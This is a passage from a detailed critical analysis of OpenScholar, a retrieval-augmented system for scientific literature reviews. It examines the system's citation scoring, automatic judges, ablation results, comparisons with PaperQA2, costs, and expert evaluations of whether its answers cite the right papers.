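Judging each sentence alone may also cause problems. In the nanoparticle answer, one sentence begins "This technique can cool". A reader of the previous sentence knows which technique this is, but the judge has only the sentence and the cited paragraph. It might identify the technique correctly from the paragraph, or it might report that there isn't enough information.

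Sentences with several citations are also hard to score. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims and two citations, where the first source supports the whole sentence and the second supports only the second claim. Gao's rule treats the second citation as superfluous, although a careful writer might well include it. *ALiiCE* instead splits each sentence into single claims and scores the citations for each. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes this as part of a wider move towards finer-grained scoring.

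Changing the definition of support can greatly change the scores. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same answers with Gao's measure and with a revised version. Under the revision, the precision of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rose from 39.5 to 72.3, while its recall rose only from 23.7 to 26.1. The revision also moved GPT-3.5's precision from 22 points below that of Llama 2 7B, a small model, to 2 points above it. OpenScholar-8B's tie with the experts might therefore not hold under another definition.

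The measure may also favour language models over people. Gao and colleagues tested an "answer" that was just the top search result, copied out and citing itself. It got almost perfect citation scores, although it scored poorly on the benchmark's separate measures of fluency and correctness. OpenScholar doesn't do this, but a model that writes with ten passages in its input may stay close to their wording. An expert is more likely to combine findings from several papers or summarise a page in one sentence. Such sentences are often more useful, but they are harder to match to a single paragraph. This may help explain why OpenScholar-70B scored 12 points above experienced researchers, although the study didn't test this explanation.

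Some sentences shouldn't need a citation. For *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people examine 1,200 answers that four language models had written from retrieved passages. The annotators traced 87% of the statements to the passages. Another 9.3% followed from something the answer had already said, such as the result of a calculation, and most of the rest came from the model's own knowledge. A measure like Gao's counts all the statements that weren't traced to the passages as unsupported. If experts' answers are similar, this would lower their recall by several points, but again it wouldn't affect their precision.

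The annotators also rated the citations from 1 to 5. A version of Gao's F1 correlated only 0.22 with their ratings of whole answers, while Xu and colleagues' measure reached 0.67. The comparison favours the latter because Xu and colleagues asked the annotators to consider things that Gao's measure doesn't cover, such as whether a more credible source was available. Still, it suggests that citation F1 is a weak measure of what people consider good citing.

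### How well the judge agrees with people

All these scores also depend on the automatic judge's decisions. Gao and colleagues compared their own automatic judge with human checkers and found good agreement. The two agreed 85% of the time on whether citations fully supported a sentence and 78% of the time on whether an individual citation was useful. Their average scores were even closer. For one version of ChatGPT, recall was 74.7 when people judged it and 75.3 when measured automatically.

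These results are reassuring about the formulas, but they come from tests that used TRUE as the judge, and Asai and colleagues used a different one. The questions were also general, and the models answered them from Wikipedia and the web.

Yue and colleagues tested their judge on 242 examples from Bing's AI search that they had labelled by hand. It gave the correct label, out of three, 75% of the time. It was weakest on contradictions, with an F1 score of 44 out of 100. On a larger set of artificial examples, its accuracy was 56%.

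The most thorough test is *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024). It combines seven datasets in which people had marked whether a source supported a claim, each balanced so that half of its claims were supported. The table gives results for the judge as Asai and colleagues used it, with no further training. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", and random guessing would score about 50.

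| Dataset | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted (% of all claims) | Supported claims rejected (% of all claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 55.7 | 32.4 | 9.6 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 64.6 | 27.3 | 6.5 |
| HAGRID | 68.6 | 26.9 | 2.6 |
| LFQA | 71.4 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 76.3 | 16.7 | 6.8 |
| BEGIN | 78.9 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| AttributedQA | 80.5 | 16.5 | 2.6 |

The judge did worst on ExpertQA, where it was barely better than guessing. ExpertQA's questions come from specialists in many fields and are the most like those in ScholarQABench. Unsupported claims that the judge wrongly accepted made up 32.4% of all claims. Since half of all claims were unsupported, it accepted about 65% of the unsupported ones.

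On every dataset, the judge accepted bad citations more often than it rejected good ones, which makes the experts' low scores even harder to explain. If it had judged their answers as it did those in ExpertQA, it would have accepted about 65% of their cited sentences even if every citation had been bad. Yet only 44% of their citations counted. A few presumably didn't count because they were superfluous, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The judge must have behaved differently on ScholarQA-Multi, perhaps because the sentences are denser or the passages longer.

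Long inputs are probably a problem for the judge. Yue and colleagues trained it on inputs of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), usually with one reference at a time. An OpenScholar passage has about 250 words, so two joined together exceed that length. *ALiiCE* points out that a judge may lose part of the evidence when joined passages are too long for it. Sentences with several citations are common in literature reviews, and the preprint doesn't describe what happens to long inputs.

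The human labels may explain part of the poor result on ExpertQA. GPT-4 did little better, with a macro-F1 of 56.5 or 59.2 depending on the prompt. Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's mistakes and attributed about 27% to a difference in the text available, since people had often read the whole web page while the model had only an extract. Another 66% were failures to notice details. In one example, GPT-3.5 accepted a source saying that a man "fell out of favor with the regime" as support for the claim that he became a traitor.

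That was a different model, but the OpenScholar judge probably makes similar mistakes. In science, a detail such as whether a study involved mice or patients can matter a great deal.

Better judges than OpenScholar's were available. TRUE had higher average scores than the OpenScholar judge in AttributionBench. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) compared TRUE, a newer model called MiniCheck, and a judge from the same family as OpenScholar's. MiniCheck was best on the dataset of questions about scientific papers, and TRUE was best on the other two datasets.

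Asai and colleagues don't report checking the automatic citation judge against their experts' ratings, although they did this for the grader that rates organisation, coverage and relevance. Their human evaluators didn't score citation precision or recall either, and the team leaves a detailed human analysis of citation accuracy to future work. So the study has no human estimate of how often OpenScholar's citations, or the experts', support the claims they are cited for.

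Errors by the judge matter much more for the comparison with experts than for the comparison with GPT-4o. No plausible error could close the gap between GPT-4o's 0.1 and OpenScholar-8B's 47.9. But the experts and OpenScholar-8B are only a tenth of a point apart, and they write differently. If the judge scored sentences that repeat a passage's wording even slightly too high, the experts could actually be well ahead. OpenScholar-8B could also be ahead, since it cites many more papers and may lose more points to long inputs and superfluous citations. The study is better described as finding no difference with a rough measure than as showing that the two are equally accurate.

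### Citations in the correctness score

Citations and excerpts also affect OpenScholar-8B's 6.1-point lead over GPT-4o in "correctness", because 40% of that score comes from four general qualities: length, expertise, citations and excerpts. If the four count equally, citations and excerpts are worth 20 points together, and a 6.1-point difference on those two would be enough to produce the whole lead.

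GPT-4o could get some credit even for citing papers that don't exist, because the score rewards having citations and the preprint doesn't mention checking at this stage that the papers are real.

Perplexity Pro's result suggests that presentation affects scores. It searches the web, but it scored 40.0 for correctness, five points below GPT-4o without retrieval. One possible reason is that the team couldn't collect the excerpts behind its citations.

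Including the general qualities also makes the scoring of scientific content look more consistent than it is. For ten questions, two experts each wrote a list of what a good answer should contain, and the team scored the same answers with both lists. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the general qualities included and 0.60 without them.

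## Which parts of OpenScholar improve its citations

When the OpenScholar team put GPT-4o inside their system, its citation F1 on the 100 computer science questions (ScholarQA-CS) rose from 0.1 to 39.5. The system gave GPT-4o papers to cite, used a reranker to choose which passages it saw, and instructed it to criticise and correct its own draft. The preprint includes enough intermediate results to estimate what each change contributed. Most of the improvement came from finding papers and choosing the right passages. Self-criticism helped GPT-4o but had no measurable effect on the citations of the team's own 8B model.

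### From question to answer

The example below uses the question about how to cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles. It follows the steps Asai and colleagues describe, but its searches and comments are invented.

OpenScholar searches three places, starting with its own collection of papers. The team split each paper's text into 250-word blocks and added the paper's title to each block, which gave 234 million passages. A small model called the retriever, with 110 million parameters, converted every passage in advance into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. It then converts the question in the same way and picks the 100 passages whose numbers are closest. It can therefore find a passage about "damping a trapped silica sphere" that shares hardly any words with the question.

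OpenScholar also searches Semantic Scholar, which works poorly on long questions, so the writing model first turns the question into keywords, such as "levitated optomechanics". OpenScholar then collects the abstracts of the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. Finally, it runs the original question through a web search engine, restricted to academic sites, and takes the top ten results, with their full text if it is free.

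In the benchmark tests, OpenScholar could find papers published after January 2023 only through these two outside searches, because the tests used an older version of its collection that ended that month. The current collection runs to October 2024.

The three searches together return at least a hundred passages and sometimes a thousand. For a question that needs several papers, the reranker selects only ten of these for the writing model to start with. The retriever has to convert passages before anyone asks a question, so it can make only a rough comparison. The reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it might detect, for instance, that a passage is about the temperature of the particle's material and not its motion. Processing 234 million passages this way would take far too long, so the reranker is used only on passages the searches return.

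OpenScholar allows at most three passages from any one paper and gives extra weight to highly cited papers. Both rules affect which papers appear in the answer.

The writing model drafts an answer from the ten passages, with numbered citations. It then writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that it leaves out cooling in an optical cavity. If a comment asks for missing material, the model also writes a new search query, and OpenScholar searches and reranks again. The model revises the answer once for each comment, using the original passages and any new ones. It writes all the comments on the first draft, because writing new ones after each revision would take longer.

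In the last step, the model looks for scientific claims that lack proper support and adds citations to passages it already has. It doesn't delete claims that remain unsupported. The model is also checking its own work, so if it misread a passage while writing, it may well misread it again.

### How the team trained the 8B model

Any capable language model can write OpenScholar's answers. OpenScholar-8B uses a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on examples that the larger Llama 3.1 70B generated within the same system.

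OpenScholar's developers picked 10,000 papers published after 2017 and had a language model write literature-review questions from the abstracts. They ran the questions through OpenScholar, with the 70B model writing the answers, and kept the drafts and comments as well as the final versions.

The 70B model also filtered the results. It compared each final answer with the first draft and kept whichever it judged better. It chose the draft about 20% of the time, because the revisions had over-edited the answer or made it repetitive. It then gave the chosen answer two scores out of five, one for organisation and one for factual precision and citation accuracy. The team discarded any answer that scored below 4.5 on either.

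The 8B model learned from these examples how to answer questions, comment on drafts and revise drafts in response to comments. The team mixed these examples with existing scientific and general training data, for a total of about 130,000 examples. They wanted the small model to write better answers without needing the cycle of comments and revisions.

### Plain retrieval compared with the full system

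The preprint also reports results for each model with plain retrieval (one search and one draft). The table gives citation F1 on the four sets of questions that require several papers to answer.

| System | ScholarQA-CS | ScholarQA-Multi | ScholarQA-Bio | ScholarQA-Neuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, plain retrieval | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
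| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain retrieval | 26.1 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, closed-book | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain retrieval | 24.5 | 41.4 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| OpenScholar-70B | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |

Plain retrieval, which is a single search with no checking, accounts for 31 of the 39 points GPT-4o gains on the computer science questions, or 79%. Its share of the gain is 84% on ScholarQA-Multi, 70% on ScholarQA-Bio and 50% on ScholarQA-Neuro.

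The full system still improves citations considerably, although the gain varies widely. OpenScholar-70B scores 21 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B with plain retrieval on computer science, but only 2 points higher on biomedicine. For GPT-4o, the steps beyond plain retrieval add between 6 points (ScholarQA-Multi) and 22 points (ScholarQA-Neuro).

OpenScholar-8B's citation scores are 13 to 22 points higher than with plain retrieval, but part of this gain comes from its special training. The team also ran the full system with the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, without that training. On computer science questions, the ordinary model's citation score is 0 on its own, 26.1 with plain retrieval and 42.3 with OpenScholar's other steps. Training raises the score to 47.9, the smallest of the three gains on these questions.

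The extra steps matter less when one paper can answer the question, probably because a single search is more likely to find everything the answer needs. On the three older datasets of such questions, OpenScholar-GPT-4o scores 3 to 9 points higher than GPT-4o with plain retrieval, and OpenScholar-8B scores 5 to 9 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B.

Plain retrieval uses only the team's own collection, while the full system also searches Semantic Scholar and the web. Some of the gain credited to reranking and revision may therefore come from having more papers to choose from. None of the preprint's removal tests excludes the outside searches, so there is no way to tell how much.

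The study's headline result on correctness was that OpenScholar-8B beat GPT-4o without retrieval by about six points on the computer science questions. That lead disappeared when GPT-4o used plain retrieval from the same collection, scoring 52.4 to OpenScholar-8B's 51.1. OpenScholar-8B still led by 17 points in citation F1.

### Removing one step at a time

The team also reran the computer science questions with one step removed from the full system each time. In the table, "citation check" is the final step, in which the model looks for unsupported claims.

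| What the team removed | OpenScholar-8B: citation F1 | OpenScholar-8B: correctness | OpenScholar-GPT-4o: citation F1 | OpenScholar-GPT-4o: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9 | 51.3 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| Reranking | 28.2 | 49.6 | 22.9 | 52.4 |
| Feedback | 50.2 | 51.1 | 31.0 | 55.1 |
| Citation check | 44.0 | 49.3 | 30.6 | 55.6 |
| Special training | 42.3 | 49.4 | – | – |

Reranking improves citations far more than any other part of OpenScholar. Without it, citation F1 falls by 20 points for OpenScholar-8B and 17 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o. OpenScholar-8B's correctness hardly changes, so its answers still contain most of what they should, but the passages they cite support them much less often. This would happen if the model filled the gaps left by poor passages with things it learned in training.

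OpenScholar-GPT-4o scores 22.9 without reranking, which is worse than the 31.1 that GPT-4o gets from plain retrieval with one search and one draft. OpenScholar still criticizes and revises its draft and checks its citations, but it does so with badly chosen passages. This is probably because its candidate passages come from three searches that rank them differently, and the reranker puts them in a common order. According to the notes that Asai and colleagues published with their code, the software takes the first passages listed in its input file when reranking is off. Removing the reranker may also have removed the limit of three passages per paper and the weight for citation counts, since the preprint describes both as part of the same stage.

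Other systems also benefit from reranking, though less than OpenScholar does. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) describes a system that writes whole literature surveys. Without reranking, the system's citation F1 fell by 4.8% in computer science and 4.6% in medicine. Removing a step that widens the range of cited papers lowered F1 by 3.1% and 2.7%, respectively.

*Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026) tested several search methods on questions generated from known papers, so each search had a known correct paper. Answers scored 0.36 to 1.18 points higher, depending on the method, when the search had found that paper. Reranking improved on a basic search, but having a model rephrase the question did not. On one type of question, rephrasing lowered the share of searches with the correct paper in the top three from 46% to 40%.

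OpenScholar would probably have done about as well with an off-the-shelf reranker as with the one its team trained. The team took an existing reranker and trained it on scientific passages that a Llama model had scored for relevance. Some of the same people later built another literature tool at Ai2, and *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares eight rerankers for it, using a standard measure of how close a ranking comes to the ideal order, where 1 is perfect. OpenScholar's reranker scored 0.906, the lowest of the eight. The best, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, scored 0.927. The differences are small, and GPT-4o supplied the relevance ratings. The OpenScholar reranker in this test is also larger than the one in the preprint, so it may not be the same model.

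### Why feedback helps only one of the models

Removing feedback lowers OpenScholar-GPT-4o's citation F1 by 8.5 points but raises OpenScholar-8B's by 2.3. Asai and colleagues write that removing feedback causes only limited drops for the 8B model, which matches its 0.2 fall in correctness but not its rise in citation F1.

A difference of 2.3 points on 100 questions could easily be chance. The preprint gives no margins of error for these tests, and the models' output is partly random, so a second run would give slightly different answers. There is no sign that feedback helps the small model's citations, but the result is too weak to conclude that it harms them.

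The training may explain this. OpenScholar-8B learned from answers that a larger model had mostly already revised, so that it could do without the revisions. If the training worked, its first drafts should have much of what feedback would add. GPT-4o had no such training, so it had more to gain from feedback.

Another possible explanation is that a small model isn't very good at revising. Even the 70B model chose its first draft over its revision about one time in five, and an 8B model may over-edit more often. Both explanations could be true. Testing feedback on the untrained 8B model would help distinguish them, but the preprint doesn't include such a test.

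Feedback may also increase the number of papers an answer cites, which citation F1 doesn't measure. On ScholarQA-Multi, OpenScholar-8B cited an average of 21.6 papers per answer, but its first draft had only ten passages, so more than half of those papers presumably came from the later searches. A reader who wants a broad list of papers might value the extra ones even if the share of good citations stays the same.

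*Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from a similar step. Several rounds of self-criticism and revision raised its system's citation recall from 0.71 to 0.77. Giving the writing model the system's own "paper cards" instead of plain abstracts had already raised recall twice as much, from 0.59 to 0.71. The test covered only five topics, but as in the OpenScholar results, the model's source material mattered more than how often it revised.

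The final citation check adds 3.9 points to OpenScholar-8B's score and 8.9 to OpenScholar-GPT-4o's. These gains are unsurprising because the check inserts missing citations, and every sentence without a citation counts as a failure when recall is measured.

These drops don't measure each step's share of the total improvement. For OpenScholar-GPT-4o, the drops from removing reranking, feedback and the citation check add up to 34 points, but the whole system is only 8.4 points better than plain retrieval. The steps depend on each other. For example, feedback triggers new searches, which bring in more passages for the reranker to sort. The tests are better evidence for the steps' order of importance than for the size of each effect, and they cover only the smallest of the four question sets.

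The preprint's abstract credits the collection, the retriever and the self-feedback loop with improving off-the-shelf models. *Now in Nature* (2026), Ai2's statement on the published version, instead credits "a careful approach to retrieval, ranking, and citation handling". The results of the removal tests are closer to Ai2's statement, at least for the 8B model.

### More passages can make citations worse

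To test whether supplying more would help, the team gave Llama 3.1 8B between 5 and 25 passages on the computer science questions. The model can accept up to 128,000 tokens, enough for hundreds of passages.

Giving the untrained Llama 3.1 8B ten passages instead of five improved its correctness. With more than ten, its correctness and citations both got worse, and its citation F1 fell as low as 10. OpenScholar-8B and Llama 3.1 70B also declined somewhat, but their citation F1 stayed at around 40.

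When given 20 passages, a small model seems to lose track of which claim came from which passage, so it gives a sentence the wrong citation number or none at all. The special training helped most when there were many passages. With ten, it added less than six points to the full system's citation F1, but with many more, the trained model scored up to four times as high as the untrained one.

The decline also helps to explain why reranking has such a large effect. Because a model can't use a hundred passages well, it matters which ten the reranker puts first.

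### PaperQA2: the same model with a different system

PaperQA2 also runs on GPT-4o, so it shows what the same model can do with a different way of finding and preparing evidence. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues built it at FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, and describe how it works in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024).

PaperQA2 is an agent, meaning the model selects each next step. It can search for papers by keyword, look at the results, and search again with different keywords. It can also follow citations from a useful paper to the papers it cites and the papers that cite it.

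PaperQA2 differs from OpenScholar most in how it prepares the passages. It takes the 30 or so that best match the question and has a large language model read each one, summarise what it says about the question, and score its relevance. The model then writes the answer from the best summaries. OpenScholar gives its writing model the original passages.

Skarlinski and colleagues ran their own removal tests on multiple-choice questions about details buried in recent biology papers. Accuracy fell significantly when they took out the step that scores and summarises passages. It improved clearly when the model examined 10 passages instead of 1, with smaller gains from 10 to 30. When a weak model (GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B) wrote the summaries, accuracy was lower than with no summaries. OpenScholar's reranker has only 340 million parameters, far fewer than either model, but it only has to score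 passages, which is much easier than summarising them.

In the OpenScholar preprint, PaperQA2 has a higher citation F1 than OpenScholar-8B on three of the four sets, although the two are nearly tied on computer science.

| Question set | PaperQA2 | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar-GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS | 48.0 | 47.9 | 39.5 |
| ScholarQA-Multi | 47.2 | 42.8 | 37.5 |
| ScholarQA-Bio | 56.7 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
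| ScholarQA-Neuro | 56.0 | 56.8 | 43.5 |

By the study's measure, OpenScholar-8B does not cite more accurately than PaperQA2. Readers of the abstract could easily assume it does, because the abstract mentions only PaperQA2's lower score for correctness.

On ScholarQA-Multi, PaperQA2 had higher citation precision than OpenScholar-8B (53.1 against 42.5) but slightly lower recall (42.2 against 43.2). Its answers were also much shorter, averaging 167 words and about three cited papers, compared with 579 words and about 22 papers for OpenScholar-8B. If precision is the same for every paper cited, a PaperQA2 answer contains fewer than two good citations and an OpenScholar-8B answer about nine. An automatic grader gave PaperQA2 3.46 out of 5 for coverage and OpenScholar-8B 4.44. PaperQA2's answer may be better for checking a single fact, but three papers are not much use for a literature review.

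The comparison has another weakness. The OpenScholar team supplied the PDFs that PaperQA2 used, and found them partly with OpenScholar's own search. PaperQA2's good score therefore depends partly on that search and doesn't measure how well PaperQA2 finds papers by itself.

Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2's citations on a different task. They used it to write encyclopedia-style articles about human genes, and experts graded a sample of the statements without knowing where they came from. The experts judged that the sources supported 86% of the cited statements, compared with 71% in the matching Wikipedia articles. Articles about single genes are probably easier to source than answers to research questions, but the gap between 86% and the 53% precision in the OpenScholar study is another sign that the automatic measure is strict.

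### How much depends on the model

On the same computer science questions, GPT-4o's citation score was 0.1 from memory, 31.1 with plain retrieval, 39.5 inside OpenScholar and 48.0 inside PaperQA2. The differences came from the text it was given and the steps the software had it follow. Without retrieval, no model of any size scored above 0.7 on any set of questions.

The choice of model also matters. With plain retrieval on the neuroscience questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 58.1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.8 and GPT-4o scored 21.9. This 36-point spread between models using the same collection is larger than the effect of any step in the removal tests. On the computer science questions, the spread was only 7 points.

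OpenScholar-GPT-4o has the lowest citation F1 of the three OpenScholar versions on every set except ScholarQA-Bio, where it is just ahead of OpenScholar-8B. This is surprising, because GPT-4o was the most capable of the three models in general and experts liked its OpenScholar answers best. One possible reason is that it writes more and cites less. On ScholarQA-Multi, its answers were 24% longer than OpenScholar-8B's but cited fewer than half as many papers, which probably left more sentences without a citation. GPT-4o may also paraphrase more freely, which may lower its score from the automatic judge. In that case, its low F1 is partly due to the scoring method.

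Singh and colleagues later ran OpenScholar-GPT-4o and PaperQA2 on the computer science questions again, this time using GPT-4o to judge whether citations supported the claims. They also gave PaperQA2 the search system from their new tool. PaperQA2, which had led by 8.5 points, scored 25.3, and OpenScholar-GPT-4o scored 25.9. Either the new judge or the new search system could explain the change. OpenScholar-GPT-4o had scored 39.5 in the earlier test, so these scores are hard to compare across tests.

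In the same test, their own tool scored 48.1 with one version of Anthropic's Claude and 52.1 with an older one. The model first extracts exact quotes from the passages, then writes each section of the answer from the quotes assigned to it. This method may well help, but the tool also used a different model from the two systems it beat, so the test can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. STORM, a system for writing Wikipedia-like articles, scored 40.2, between those two systems.

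### What an answer costs

The preprint estimates the cost of answering one computer science question. For the Llama models, which the team ran on their own machines, it uses the prices of a commercial hosting company.

| System | Cost per question | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain retrieval | $0.0001 | 26.1 |
| OpenScholar-8B | $0.003 | 47.9 |
| OpenScholar-70B | $0.01 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o, closed-book | $0.006 | 0.1 |
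| GPT-4o, plain retrieval | $0.01 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | $0.05 | 39.5 |
| PaperQA2 | $0.30–2.30 | 48.0 |

OpenScholar-8B costs less than a third of a cent per answer, half as much as GPT-4o answering from memory. This is about 30 times the cost of giving the same small model one search and one draft, because OpenScholar-8B reads and rewrites the answer several times. Feedback did not measurably improve its citations, and turning it off would probably save much of this cost.

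PaperQA2 is expensive because GPT-4o reads and summarises every candidate passage, and the price depends on how many PDFs it goes through. Asai estimated that OpenScholar-8B is 100 times cheaper, which is true at the bottom of PaperQA2's price range, but at the top it would be more than 700 times cheaper. Skarlinski and colleagues give a similar figure for PaperQA2, $1 to $3 per question, and consider that cheap for the work it does. It is cheap compared with paying an expert for the hour or so that each ScholarQA-Multi answer took.

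Other sources give higher costs for OpenScholar than the preprint does. Times Higher Education, citing the published study, reports 1 cent or 5 cents per review. If the lower figure is for OpenScholar-8B, it is about three times the preprint's estimate. *SciRAG* (2025), which reprints the preprint's results alongside those of a newer system, lists 12 cents for OpenScholar-GPT-4o. At 1 cent, OpenScholar-8B would no longer be cheaper than GPT-4o answering from memory, but even OpenScholar-GPT-4o at 12 cents would cost less than half of PaperQA2's minimum of 30 cents.

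The estimates for the Llama models are based on the price of running a language model, so they probably leave out the cost of the search. Running all of OpenScholar independently also requires hosting the index of more than 200 million passages, which takes a lot of memory, according to the team's notes.

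## Whether OpenScholar cites the right papers

A citation can pass both of the study's automatic tests and still be a poor choice. If an answer cites a theory paper for a laboratory technique that the paper only summarises, the citation gets full credit, but a reader who follows it will learn little about the technique.

The fabrication rate and citation F1 can't detect this problem, because neither uses a list of papers that a good answer should cite. The closest automatic score is the one for coverage on ScholarQA-Multi. A language model called Prometheus assigns it, using a marking guide that mentions "a diverse range of representative papers". But Asai and colleagues found that Prometheus's coverage scores correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.10 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o and 0.15 for OpenScholar-8B), so evidence from the experts themselves is more useful.

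### The expert study

Sixteen experts in computer science, physics and biomedicine judged answers to the 108 ScholarQA-Multi questions. They compared an expert-written answer with one from closed-book GPT-4o, OpenScholar-8B or OpenScholar-GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. They scored both and chose the better one or declared a tie. Twelve of the 16 had also written answers for the benchmark, but none judged answers to their own questions.

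| | GPT-4o, closed-book | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar-GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the expert's answer | 31.9% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| Tied | 13.8% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Lost to the expert's answer | 54.2% | 36.9% | 23.2% |
| Rated useful | 69.7% | 72.1% | 80.0% |
| Coverage (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Organisation (1–5) | 4.63 | 3.82 | 4.47 |
| Relevance to the question (1–5) | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.30 |

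OpenScholar-8B won 50.8% of its comparisons with the experts, and because some of the others were ties, it won clearly more often than it lost. Its advantage was in coverage, where it scored 0.7 points higher than the experts. It scored lower than they did for organisation and relevance.

One to three experts judged each pair of answers. Asai and colleagues report agreement of 0.68 between the experts but don't name the statistic. If 0.68 is the share of judgements that matched, the experts disagreed nearly a third of the time.

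The judges' ratings of the expert-written answers also depended on which model's answers appeared beside them. The reported differences imply that the judges rated about 84% of the expert answers useful next to GPT-4o's, 63% next to OpenScholar-8B's and 58% next to OpenScholar-GPT-4o's. Different judges may account for some of this. But a short answer probably also looks less thorough beside a long one, and GPT-4o's answers were about as short as the experts'.

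The judges' instructions didn't include checking citations. The usefulness score should still reflect the choice of papers, because an answer counts as useful only if it scores 4 or 5, and the description of a 4 includes "a great set of papers highly related to my question". But the judges can't have applied that description strictly. They rated 70% of closed-book GPT-4o's answers useful, even though its citation precision on the same questions was 0.8 out of 100, which means most of its references would have been no help to a judge who looked them up.

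The judges also had little time to check the cited papers. They spent an average of five minutes on each comparison. An expert's answer and one from OpenScholar-GPT-4o total about 1,000 words, which takes around four minutes to read and leaves about a minute to check around 16 cited papers.

Judges could explain their choices if they wanted to, and Asai and colleagues analysed a random sample of 59 explanations. Coverage came up in 29% of them, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citations in 9%, or about five explanations. The citations category included whether an answer cited the key papers in its field. Nobody had asked the judges about citations, so the low figure doesn't show that they were happy with them. Some who did mention citations complained that the papers were outdated or less relevant than more representative work.

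The win rates are therefore good evidence that experts like reading OpenScholar's answers, but very weak evidence about whether it cites the right papers.

### Answer length

Experts may also have preferred OpenScholar's answers because they were longer. In the preprint, answers average 716 words for OpenScholar-GPT-4o, 579 for OpenScholar-8B and 290 for the experts. Times Higher Education reports different averages from the published article, with 1,447 and 706 words for the two versions and 424 for the experts. It isn't clear from the news report which version averaged 1,447 words, or why the numbers changed.

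To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues randomly chose 50 of the questions and had GPT-4o summarise OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers in under 300 words, though the summaries averaged 333. Experts then compared the summaries with the expert-written answers in the same way as before, and preferred the summary or declared a tie 75% of the time.

The full-length answers won or tied 76.8% of the time, so shortening them barely changed this figure. However, the preprint doesn't report wins and ties separately, so shortening could have turned many wins into ties without changing the total. The team also didn't repeat the test with OpenScholar-8B, whose lead over the experts was much smaller and which relied more on coverage.

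The summaries scored higher for coverage (4.6) than the full answers (4.38), even though a summary can't cover more than the text it summarises. The 50 questions may have been easier, or the judges may have given credit for clear writing. Either way, the coverage score is a poor guide to how much of the literature an answer includes.

### Poor citations in popular answers

The preprint includes several pairs of answers with the judges' comments, which are more informative about the choice of papers than the scores. On the photonics question about cooling levitated nanoparticles, the judge preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer for its detail but added that "the citations are not well chosen". The answer cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques, and some of its papers weren't the most representative in the field.

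The complaint is easy to confirm from the answer. OpenScholar-GPT-4o introduces parametric feedback cooling, in which experimenters measure a particle's position and push back against its motion. One of the two papers it cites there is a theoretical treatment of cavity cooling, a different method. That paper may well describe feedback cooling as background, in which case the citation would count as supported. The expert-written answer instead cites a 2011 paper by Tongcang Li and colleagues, whose experiment cooled a particle from room temperature to 1.5 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. The judge still gave OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer 5 out of 5 for coverage and the expert's answer 4.

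Another photonics question asked which recent experiments had verified the Casimir force, a tiny attraction between surfaces in a vacuum. The expert described studies from 2017, 2019 and 2021. OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer was older: the papers it gives dates for are from 2006, 2009 and 2012, and the judge objected that its experiments were too old for a question about recent progress. The answer also describes experiments "by Chan et al." but cites a 2009 paper by Klimchitskaya and colleagues instead of the original. This answer also got 5 out of 5 for coverage.

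One computer science question asked for the latest work on adapting a certain kind of language model for search. The expert's answer centred on models from 2023 and 2024, while OpenScholar-8B mostly cited papers from 2021 and 2022. The judge acknowledged that the expert covered more recent work, but found OpenScholar-8B's answer more comprehensive and slightly preferred it because the question seemed to come from a novice. OpenScholar-8B received full marks on all three scales.

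Judges could also be careless about what the experts had cited. For a question about generating synthetic reasoning problems, the judge marked down the expert's answer for discussing "only" two or three papers, but that answer cites six. OpenScholar-8B's answer, which the judge preferred, lists the same paper twice, as items 3 and 5.

These examples show that an answer could get top marks in the study with badly chosen citations. But there are only a few of them, and the team chose which ones to print, so we can't tell from them how often OpenScholar cites the wrong papers.

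### What determines which papers OpenScholar cites

In a University of Washington statement, Asai recalls that the team's first attempt, which used Google's search data, sometimes cited papers that "weren't the most relevant", relied on a single paper or drew on a random blog post. The team got rid of the blog posts by building a collection of scientific papers, but that collection also has limits.

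The database OpenScholar searches contains only open-access papers, so OpenScholar can retrieve at most the abstract of a paywalled one. If a paywalled paper reports an important measurement in its results section, OpenScholar may find the measurement only in a free paper that repeats it, and cite that paper instead. Asai and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to fields where access to papers is more restricted.

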